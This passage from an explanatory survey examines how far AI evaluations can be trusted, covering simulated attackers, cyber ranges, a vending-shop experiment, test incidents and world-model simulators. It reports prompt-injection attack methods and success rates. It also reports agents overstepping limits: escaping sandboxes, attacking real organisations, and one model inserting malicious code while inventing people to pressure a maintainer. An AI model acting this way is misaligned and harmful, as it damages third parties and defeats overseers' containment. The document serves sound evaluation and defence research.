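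$$TVD = \frac{1}{2} \sum_z \left| P(z \mid a = 1) - P(z \mid a = 0) \right|$$

Here $z$ stands for each possible answer. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. In the coaching example, asking whether the man was already an athlete would give a distance of $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. A small distance can arise by chance, so testers need enough runs to tell drift from noise. Lin and colleagues found evidence of drift in several major families of language models.

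To reduce drift, they fix more of the user's traits in advance. They run both versions, ask the simulated users about a trait that matters, and pick one answer at random from the combined results. They then add that answer to the user's description in both versions and rerun the comparison. In the example, the man would be an athlete with both coaches or with neither.

Adding traits reduced the bias substantially when they were relevant to both the system's behaviour and the outcome. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse. The method also cannot guarantee a fair comparison, because describing a trait to a language model differs from selecting people who have it, and the simulated user can still drift in any trait the description doesn't fix. Even if the method removes all of the drift, both versions will have been tested on the same simulated user, who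 may still be unlike any real one.

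## What does surviving a simulated attacker show?

If a simulated attacker tricks the airline's agent into revealing a passenger's address, and can do it again, the agent has a weakness. If the attacker fails, the airline knows only that this attacker did not find a weakness in the attempts it had. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a test of a defence can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

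Even a good attacker can miss a real weakness. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI attackers 400 times against a computer system known to be vulnerable. The most reliable model fully exploited it in 85% of its runs, so a single run with that model had a 15% chance of underestimating the problem. More runs would reduce that chance, but they would not reveal attacks that the model never tries. The researchers warn that this model may miss attacks that link several services.

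A successful attack is stronger evidence, provided a real attacker could do the same thing. OpenAI checked this with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other AI systems. The model practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

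Testers also have to check that an attack recorded as successful made the system do something wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Only one of the ten was a request that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking the rules. The others were borderline or harmless, so a model could fail the test without doing anything wrong.

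### Skill, goals and persistence

A simulated attacker should be at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers and pursue the same goals. Most of the evidence concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the system under test reads while it works.

An attacker's skill includes the ability to learn from failure. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini in AgentDojo, a set of mock workplaces with email, banking and travel tools. A standard attack with fixed wording never succeeded, but an automated attacker that revised its attempts succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and in half of those it needed at most 58 queries.

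A skilled attacker can also miss a model's weaknesses by pursuing the wrong goals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, but contestants still made it carry out 13 of the 37 harmful actions they tried to trigger. Testers who happened to try only actions from the other 24 would have recorded no successes.

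Persistence can change the result even when the attackers and their goals stay the same. According to OpenAI, testers at CAISI, a US government body, first thought the weaknesses they had found in an OpenAI agent were useless to attackers, but after further analysis they built an attack that worked about half the time.

The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on simulated enemies in US weapons tests, but a developer testing its AI system can choose its own simulated attacker.

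### Why a success rate needs a budget

Suppose that each attempt to obtain the passenger's address has a probability $p$ of success. The probability that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is:

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The table applies this to two invented agents:

| Attempts allowed | Agent A, $p$ = 1% | Agent B, $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
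| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

An attacker's success rate cannot be interpreted without the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of breaking agent A and a 0.1% chance of breaking agent B. If one company allows 10 attempts against A and another allows 1,000 against B, they will report success rates of about 10% and 63%, and B will look far worse even though it is ten times harder to break on each attempt.

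Published comparisons have given some attacks more tries than others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an established rival. The new attack was allowed 392 responses from the model for each request, while the rival was allowed one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, with no attack added, and got at least one success on 83% of them when they collected 50 responses per request. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, although the two studies used different scoring programs.

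An attacker's budget also needs a definition of what counts as one attempt. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that in automated testing services an "attempt" may be one message or a whole sequence in which the attacker reacts to earlier replies. In the Gray Swan contest, people could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

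The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened in earlier attempts. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues compared an AI attacker making separate attempts with one that made the same number of queries in sequence and could see the earlier results. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

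An attacker that keeps repeating one idea does worse than the formula predicts. In an older post on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), OpenAI noted that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. The automated attacker in Nasr and colleagues' study usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

Differences between goals also matter. Suppose an attacker has 100 goals. Against one agent, each attempt at any goal has a 1% chance of success. Against another, the attacker always achieves one goal and never achieves the rest. With one attempt per goal, the attacker's average success rate is 1% against both agents. With 100 attempts per goal, the attacker can expect to achieve about 63 goals against the first agent but only one against the second. Testers should therefore report results for each goal and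 at several attempt budgets.

### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, such as extra instructions to the model, additional training and filters for detecting attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

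They also held a contest with over 500 participants, and 29 of the contest's scenarios were also used to test one of their automated attackers. Each scenario combined a task, an attacker's goal, a model and a defence.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated attacker, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

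The automated attacker did better than the other two people who tried all 29 scenarios. Comparing it with all the participants together is uneven, because hundreds of people could work on a scenario separately while it had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect it would have done considerably better with several runs.

By July 2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people in at least one setting. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it could test its attacks on the target before choosing one.

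The figures of 100% and 13% for human attackers are not comparable, because Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, while Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates. GPT-5.1 also joined the Gray Swan contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it missed.

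Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6, in the same contest scenarios. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so it may have learned to resist this attacker without becoming as resistant to others. To check this, Wallace and colleagues kept some strong attacks and some entire types of task out of the training. Between 11% and just under 50% of the attacks in these groups succeeded. These figures are much less reassuring than 4%, though they do not predict failures in use, because the groups were deliberately difficult and some of the scoring was faulty.

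A test can also combine human and automated attackers. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They used two automated attackers and paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of work. They then replayed every attack found against six models in mock banking tasks, and counted a case as broken if any attack worked. The defence cut the share of cases broken from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Zhang and colleagues call these figures an "empirical worst-case". Pooling the attacks makes the test harder than any one attacker would, but the figures still cover only the attacks that were found.

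### Can a stronger attacker set an upper bound?

A tester may not need a realistic attacker if a stronger one is available. A system that survives a simulated attacker stronger than any real one should also survive the real ones, and the simulated attacker's success rate would be an upper bound on the real rate.

Dziemian and colleagues say their contest results overstate the success of real attackers, because contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find these things out. Wallace and colleagues say the same of their test, because it leaves out protections that surround the model in the finished product.

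If a simulated attacker is at least as good as the real ones at every goal that matters, has at least as much access to the system and makes at least as many attempts, a system that survives it should also survive them. Being better on average is not enough. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker outperformed two of the three people who tried every scenario, but it failed in nine scenarios that at least one participant broke. Real attackers can also share what they find, so the best of them matters more than the average.

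A simulated attacker can have more access than a real one in some ways and less in others. The Gray Swan contestants knew more than most real attackers would, but they had only one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore limit their claim to single-turn attacks, and their bound does not cover someone who can adjust an attack over a long conversation.

The success rate a tester chooses to report also matters. Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but that average includes beginners' failed attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. Someone who copied one of these attacks could therefore expect to succeed far more than 0.5% of the time.

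Attackers can also choose their goals. If an agent always fails against one of 37 attack goals and never against the others, its average failure rate is 2.7%, but an attacker who finds the weak goal will succeed every time. An upper bound should therefore use the best known attack on the weakest goal.

The main objection to the upper-bound argument is that real attackers adapt after release. They can study the product for months, exchange successful attacks and use AI tools that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. For example, a developer who had treated GPT-5.1's 13% from the contest in late 2025 as the most any attacker could achieve would have been wrong by the following July, when GPT-Red reached 84%.

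OpenAI has not released GPT-Red because of the risk of misuse, according to OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), but withholding it does not make the measured attack success rate a reliable upper bound on real attackers' success. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the contestants when it had to write a single attack, and did much better when it could test its attacks on the target first. During GPT-Red's development, later versions were also generally better at breaking any given version of the system they attacked. If a product stays the same while attackers improve, the success rate measured for it becomes a less and less reliable upper bound.

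Developers can respond by testing again with newer attackers. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also started a three-week bug bounty with prizes for successful prompt injections against agents running in the software that customers use. A developer that takes part can find out whether its last result still holds against current attackers and fix new weaknesses before more people learn to exploit them.

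## Can mock software and networks stand in for the real ones?

Most tests of what an agent might do take place in mock software or on a mock network, unlike Gray Swan's bug bounty. The engineers who build such an environment decide which parts of reality to copy, and whatever they leave out limits what the results can show. They also have to keep the environment closed. In several tests in 2026, AI agents reached real organisations.

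### What "The Last Ones" contains

A *cyber range* is a mock computer network for practising attacks and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to find out how much of a cyberattack an AI agent can carry out alone. AISI says that experts build them from computers, services and security weaknesses, and chain the weaknesses together so that an agent has to complete one stage of the attack to reach the next. The agent starts with access to the network.

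One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring it to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

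The range has no active defenders and lacks the defensive tools that companies often use. Agents are also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access, but because of these limits it declined to conclude that the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI was just as careful in interpreting a failure. In April, Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. When a range is built as a chain of steps, an agent that fails an early step is never tested on the later ones. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

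### A harder range without defenders

AISI expected undefended ranges to soon be too easy to separate the best models, and built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

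The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it still differs from a real company in many ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences. The right-hand column of this table gives the likely effect of each one:

| Difference from a real company | Likely effect on the attack |
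|---|---|
| Automated protection runs on the computers, but nobody responds to an intrusion. | Easier |
| One Windows security feature is off because it did not work well in the simulation. | Easier |
| The computers lack security updates from September 2026 onwards. | Easier |
| A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. | Easier |
| There is no clutter from old systems. | Harder, because old systems are often weak points |
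| There are no real users. | Unclear, because staff may notice an attacker or be tricked by one |
| There are no cloud services for managing accounts. | Unclear |

The missing response team matters partly because of time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, but both count equally as successes. Suppose that a real company had a response team that was equally likely to discover and remove the intruder in any hour, and took $\tau$ hours on average. The chance of an attacker lasting $T$ hours would be:

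$$P(T) = e^{-T/\tau}$$

If $\tau$ is 24 hours, a 15.4-hour attack succeeds 53% of the time and a 42.6-hour attack succeeds 17% of the time. The 24-hour figure is invented, and an agent might work faster or more quietly if it expected defenders. But the example shows how two models with perfect scores could have very different success rates in a defended network.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets, better supporting software or human help could improve the models' performance. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. These statements can both be true, since a model's capabilities do not determine what it would achieve against defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh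 also said the mock network may be more secure than many real ones.

Designers can add some of the missing clutter to mock networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes two exercises in which the networks already contain malware and other traces of earlier intrusions. It reports that the attacking agent took over both networks when nobody defended them, so the clutter alone did not stop it.

Another option is to copy a real system. AISI spent two weeks using models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy that engineers use to try out changes. The models helped it find and fix several real problems. Unlike a weakness in an invented company, which affects no one directly, a weakness in a staging copy probably exists in the live system too, and engineers can check whether it does.

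### Judging realism one channel at a time

A mock network may copy computers accurately but leave out the people who watch them, so a single rating for its realism would mislead. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh and colleagues instead grade a test environment on fifteen dimensions. These include how realistic its network and timing are, how well it contains harm, whether testers can record what happened, and whether anyone has compared its results with real ones. Each grade is Strong, Moderate, Weak, Absent or Unclear, and applies only to a stated claim.

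Their principle of "channel specificity" requires separate evidence for each channel on which the claim depends. For example, a realistic picture of a robot gripping a cup is no evidence that the simulated grip force is right, and realistic computers in a cyber range are no evidence of how quickly a security team would react.

Singh and colleagues also distinguish repeatability from transfer, which is how well test results match results in deployment. A range that starts from the same state every time may give very stable scores, which helps AISI compare models. But the scores would be just as stable even if defenders at every real company stopped the attack in its first hour.

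To combine the grades, they use a weakest-link rule:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here $D$ is the claim about deployment, $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ is the set of dimensions the claim requires, and $e(d)$ is the grade for dimension $d$. The lowest grade among the required dimensions limits how strongly anyone may state the claim. For this purpose, Unclear counts as Absent.

In one example, an agent does well with mock websites and tools, and its developer claims that it is therefore safe to use with real accounts. The test may earn Strong grades for recording and repeatability. But it provides no evidence that permission checks would limit what the agent can do with a real account, so the grade for permission checks is Absent, and so is support for the claim. More test runs would not help. The developer can still claim that the agent completed the tasks with the mock tools.

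The Last Ones has no defenders. Under the same rule, their absence would lower the grade of a claim about well-defended networks, but not of AISI's claim about weakly defended ones, which does not depend on how defenders behave.

It also matters whether an omission makes the task easier or harder. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even though no response team was working against it. Adding a team would hardly have helped it, so the missing team doesn't weaken the evidence of its failure, although it does weaken the evidence of the newer models' success. A larger budget or a more cluttered network might still have changed the result.

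The rule has limits. People assign the grades by judgement, and Singh and colleagues warn that even a full set of Strong grades does not prove a claim or give a probability that the system is safe. The rule also depends on someone noticing that a dimension is necessary, which is easy to miss when the simulation contains no trace of what it leaves out.

### A simulated vending business and a real shop

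A simulated business can leave out conversations with customers. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs had language models run a vending machine for many simulated months. The agent started with $500, ordered stock by email and set prices. An economic model calculated how much of each product sold from factors such as its price, the day of the week and the weather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 in money and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But all the models had some bad runs, in which they misread delivery dates, forgot orders or drifted away from the business altogether.

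Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money. Staff messaged the agent and talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. After a joking request made metal cubes popular, the agent sold them at a loss. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

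The simulated customers could not have exposed the agent's tendency to give discounts too readily, because they were an equation and could not ask for one. In Singh and colleagues' terms, Vending-Bench modelled demand but had no channel for persuasion. It did give some warning of another problem, since its long runs had already shown models losing track of their situation. In one episode in the real shop, the agent claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

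The models, products and tools differed, so the comparison is not a paired trial. The shop was also unusual because nearly all its customers worked for an AI company and many enjoyed testing the agent. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still talk them into bad deals. To test whether an agent can run a shop, developers should therefore simulate customers who bargain, then check how closely they match real ones.

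### When tests reached real organisations

Vending-Bench and The Last Ones left out parts of the real world. In several tests disclosed in 2026, the problem was that the real world was within reach. The table separates the cases by what the testers had intended:

| Test | Intended internet access | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in tests built by an outside partner | None, but a connection existed by mistake | Real systems of outside organisations |
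| An OpenAI model in a test by the same partner | None, but a connection existed by mistake | A real website |
| OpenAI's internal test in July | None, but the agents broke out | Systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and accounts on other services |
| AISI's test in July | Open internet access | A public software project and the people around it |

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must retrieve hidden data from a mock network. They had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a mistake by Anthropic's partner, Irregular. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude believed it was still inside the simulation when it attacked real systems.

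OpenAI disclosed a similar case with the same partner. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in one test scenario. At least two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything until it told them.

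Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other incidents as serious.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* also includes an incident with Meta's Muse Spark model among the cases that exposed weaknesses in test environments.

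AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges, with some of the developers' safety filters off. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

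Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. These figures are not reliable failure rates, even for this test, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts on the real internet for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI could not reset the internet between runs as it could a closed network.

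### What the models believed

If an agent attacks a real company because its testers wrongly told it that everything was simulated, the incident is mainly evidence of a faulty test. The incident is stronger evidence against the model if the agent had good reason to think that real people were involved. In August, AISI described the evidence on this point as "a mixed picture" and could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real.

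AISI's follow-up was less favourable to Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

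The targets in these experiments were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its reasons were bad. But an agent that reasons this badly could also conclude that real people are simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Checking that a closed environment is closed

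"The agent has no internet access" is part of a test's specification, so checking it is a verification task. However realistic the mock companies were, the tests that Irregular ran failed this check because the model did have access. Telling the model otherwise made matters worse by giving it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

A more capable agent may escape an environment that a weaker one could not, so testers have to repeat the check. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, or agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Another attacker might still succeed where these models fail. OpenAI now monitors its models instead of relying on isolation alone.

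Testers need records of how each run was configured, too. The SC Media commentary proposes that buyers of a test should be able to learn, months later, whether their runs used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. Anthropic's search illustrates the need, since the company had to work out afterwards which runs had been connected to the internet.

Verification would not have prevented AISI's incident, because the specification included the internet connection. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. But part of the setup did fail verification, because in some runs the instructions contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also exceeded their limits in some runs with correct instructions.

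AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during runs and changed how it designs tests. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

Closing an environment makes it safer but can make it less realistic. OpenAI has stopped giving its most advanced models access to the live internet during training and uses a large store of saved web pages instead, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. A saved page can't reject malicious code or answer a message from an invented person. To learn how an agent treats people it meets online, testers would have to simulate those people too, perhaps with another language model.

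## Can an environment generated by an AI model judge another AI?

Engineers designed the mock companies and cyber ranges described above before testing began. An AI model can instead generate the environment during a test. It can respond to actions that no engineer planned for, but its responses may be wrong because nobody has specified the correct ones.

### One step in each kind of generated environment

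In software tests, a language model can play the tools. Suppose that it plays an airline's booking system. One step works like this:

1. The agent under test writes a command, such as "cancel booking K7Q2".
2. The language model receives the command, a description of the tool and the record of the test so far.
3. It writes a plausible reply, such as "Booking cancelled, $180 refunded".
4. The agent reads the reply and chooses its next action.

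Li and colleagues write this step as

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the current situation, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the situation that the model $M$ predicts. No database stands behind the reply. If the agent looks up the booking twenty steps later, the model has to work out from the record that the booking no longer exists. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in structured text environments. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, only about 60% of 50-step tests would be free of errors ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$).

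For robots and vehicles, the generator is usually a *world model*, which has learned from recordings to predict what happens after an action. Roboticists call the program that chooses the robot's actions a *policy*, and here the policy is the system under test. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, describe a system that Google DeepMind built from its video generator, Veo. One step works like this:

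1. The policy receives an instruction and pictures from the robot's four cameras, and chooses about a second of arm movements.
2. The world model receives the same pictures and the planned positions of the arms.
3. It generates the video that the four cameras would record.
4. The policy receives the new pictures and chooses its next movements.

After eight seconds, a person watches the video and marks the task as a success or a failure. The world model contains no explicit rule that objects are solid or permanent. In one generated video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

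### ToolEmu and its human check

Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early safety test with invented tools, in 2023. According to a review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. The review puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) lists bank transfers, patient records, smart locks and traffic control among the tools. The simulated users meant no harm but left out important details, so an agent could cause damage by guessing.

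Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be real risks. A developer can therefore expect most of the flagged failures to deserve attention, but cannot use the raw count as a failure rate.

The review calls the other 31.2% a "false positive rate", which is misleading because the term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. If a test flags 100 of 1,000 runs, 31 of them wrongly, and the other 900 runs are all safe, its false positive rate is 31 out of 931, or about 3%. The 68.8% also does not measure how much dangerous behaviour ToolEmu failed to flag.

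*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), a later study that used ToolEmu, reports that agents often recognised a danger when asked about it directly but failed to act on that knowledge during a task. Any unrealistic tool responses could have affected how the agents behaved during the task.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests agents in more elaborate, executable mock environments, but acknowledges that these cannot fully reproduce ambiguous situations or unreliable tools. It proposes adding tool failures first, then moving selected scenarios to staging copies of real applications, and finally running monitored trials in which a person approves any risky action. Software developers can often take the second step easily because they can send the same command to the real tool, whereas robot developers have to set up the scene again with real objects.

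### When the simulator is the unproven part

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) argues that generated environments reverse the usual relationship between a simulator and the system it tests. Engineers ordinarily build a simulator from known physics, check it, and then use it to judge a policy they do not yet trust. A world model is a learned system that nobody has certified, so using it to judge a policy means relying on one unproven system to evaluate another.

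Oefinger and colleagues say that existing methods for validating simulators assume the simulator is based on physics and can be checked against an independent standard. The FDA's guidance on medical models, for example, excludes purely machine-learned models. Oefinger and colleagues also call a world model's sim-to-real gap "immeasurable", because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded.

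This contrast is slightly overstated. The misuse of the Crater equation shows that a simulator built from equations doesn't automatically deserve trust. Developers can also measure a world model's average error by running the same policies in reality, as several studies below did. But they cannot check every generated future this way, and the most dangerous ones are the hardest to stage.

### The action-coverage gap

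A world model learns from actions that someone chose to take. A driving model may have seen thousands of hours of people staying in their lane and almost nobody steering into oncoming traffic. Formally, it learns

$$p(o' \mid o, a)$$

which is the probability of the next observation $o'$, given the current observation $o$ and the action $a$. Its estimates are reliable only for combinations of $o$ and $a$ that were common in the recordings. A new driving policy may choose others, and the world model will still generate a convincing video. Oefinger and colleagues call this the *action-coverage gap*. It is serious for safety testing, because a dangerous policy is likely to do things that careful human drivers rarely do.

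Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, measured the effect with a robot policy called OpenVLA. They had trained their world model partly on OpenVLA's own runs, so its normal actions were familiar. They then added random noise to its movements, which made them unfamiliar and much less successful. The reference was LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, rather than a real robot. The first row below is a simple average of their results on four sets of tasks:

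| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| OpenVLA with a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with more noise | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with the most noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the world model ranked the three noisy policies in the right order. But it also rated a policy that nearly always failed above the original. The 50% figure has a margin of error of 15 points, so that reversal could be due to chance, but the world model's ratings still failed to show a real difference of almost 60 points.

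A likely reason is that the training recordings contain many successful attempts, so the model generates the familiar outcome. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models likewise turned failed grasps into completed tasks. DreamTrue's own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again measured against a conventional simulator.

### A ladder of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. A world model has to pass each level before it can claim the next.

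| Level | What the world model has to show | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Generation quality | Its videos look coherent and stable. | Scores for visual quality and smoothness over time |
| L1: Action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results. | Tests of whether the generated motion follows the commanded action |
| L2: Envelope-declared | Its reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time. | Comparison with real behaviour, a description of the training conditions, a time limit, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
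| L3: Failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether the policy or the world model caused a failure at or beyond those limits. | Known signs of failure on unfamiliar inputs, and a method of assigning the cause that uses real failure data |
| L4: Verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, good results in the generated world predict good results in reality. | A measured correlation between generated and real outcomes |

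L2 resembles an ordinary simulator's domain of validation, except that its limits are set by training data rather than by a designer. A verdict counts as evidence of safety only at L4. The ladder is a proposal, and Oefinger and colleagues have not yet shown that its levels are sufficient or in the right order. L2 requires detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they say no general method exists for doing this across different kinds of robot.

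They tried the lower levels on two driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Each model generated 400 clips in response to commands such as turning, speeding up or stopping. A separate program then worked out the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| L0: distance from real video, by a standard score (lower is better) | **151.3** | 159.4 |
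| L0: the same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | **51.6** | 86.1 |
| L1: clips with the commanded manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | **54%** |
| L1: average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | **2.35 m** |
| L2: time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m, half a lane | 1.6 s | **3.2 s** |

Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better. A developer who chose the simulator for its realism would have picked the one that more often showed a manoeuvre the policy had not commanded. Even Epona got nearly half of the manoeuvres wrong. Vista's 1.6 seconds are also shorter than the 1.9 seconds the car in the earlier braking example would need to stop from 50 km/h, not counting reaction time.

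Comparing two models is enough to show that visual quality and action-following can diverge, but not how often. The comparison was slightly uneven because Vista's clips came from an earlier benchmark, while Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's. Neither model completed L2, because nobody checked their reactions against measured physical behaviour or tested whether they could reject unfamiliar inputs.

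A larger study of robot arms, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used 2,989 paired recordings and 324,000 generated segments, with the segments joined into runs of 20 to 30. It found that a world model's value as a judge depended mainly on whether the model kept following the robot's actions over a long run, rather than on short-term visual realism.

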